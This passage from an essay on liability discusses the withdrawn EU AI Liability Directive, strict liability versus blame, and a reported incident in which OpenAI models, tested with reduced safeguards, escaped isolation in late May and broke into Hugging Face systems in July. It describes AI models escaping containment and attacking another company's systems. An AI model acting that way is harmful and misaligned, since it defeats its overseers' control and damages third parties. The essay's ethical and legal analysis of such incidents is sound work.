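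A second directive, the AI Liability Directive, might have helped more. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 for claims based on fault, which companies could also have brought. Courts could have ordered developers and deployers of high-risk systems to disclose evidence. If a victim proved that a defendant had breached a duty of care, the court could also have presumed that the breach caused what the system did. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A company in Hugging Face's position therefore still has to rely on each country's ordinary negligence law and whatever evidence it can get.

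### Paying for it and being to blame for it

Strict liability decides who bears a loss without assigning blame. Under the Majalla, a child who breaks a jar pays for it out of his own property, though nobody thinks he is wicked. The judges who made Rylands pay for the flooded mine weren't accusing him of anything either. One attraction of the rule is that a victim gets paid without having to prove that a particular engineer did something shameful, and a careful company can pay without admitting wrongdoing.

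But strict liability can also hide real fault. In a negligence case about the break-in, Hugging Face's lawyers would have to ask who saw the models escape in late May, whom they told and why the test went on. Under strict liability the answers would not affect the damages, so OpenAI could pay without anyone asking. OpenAI chose to publish its own account, but another company might not.

There is also some evidence that people who pay for a harm feel they have settled more than its cost. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini report that more parents collected their children late after day-care centres in Haifa began to fine them for it, apparently because they now saw lateness as a service they were buying. An AI company isn't much like a parent, and $100 million is more of a deterrent than a few shekels, but an executive who thinks of break-ins as a budget item may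 stop thinking of them as wrongs to other people.

Hugging Face seems to have separated the question of what OpenAI owed from whether it meant harm. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that, four days after OpenAI's admission, Delangue asked the company for $100 million worth of computing power to build cyber defences, and for the details of the attack so that others in the industry could study them. The first request is about cost. The second asks for an explanation, which Kiener thinks a person who caused harm can owe even without having been at fault. Neither request contradicts Delangue's belief that OpenAI meant no harm.

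OpenAI can still be to blame even though it meant no harm, because people can be to blame for the risks they take. Models had already escaped in late May, and OpenAI saw this and let the test go on. Whoever made that decision, knowing what these models could do with their safeguards reduced, had enough knowledge and control to deserve blame for what happened in July. If the models had escaped for the first time in July, despite good isolation and close monitoring, it would be fair to say that the company should pay but that nobody had done anything seriously wrong. That might have been a real responsibility gap.
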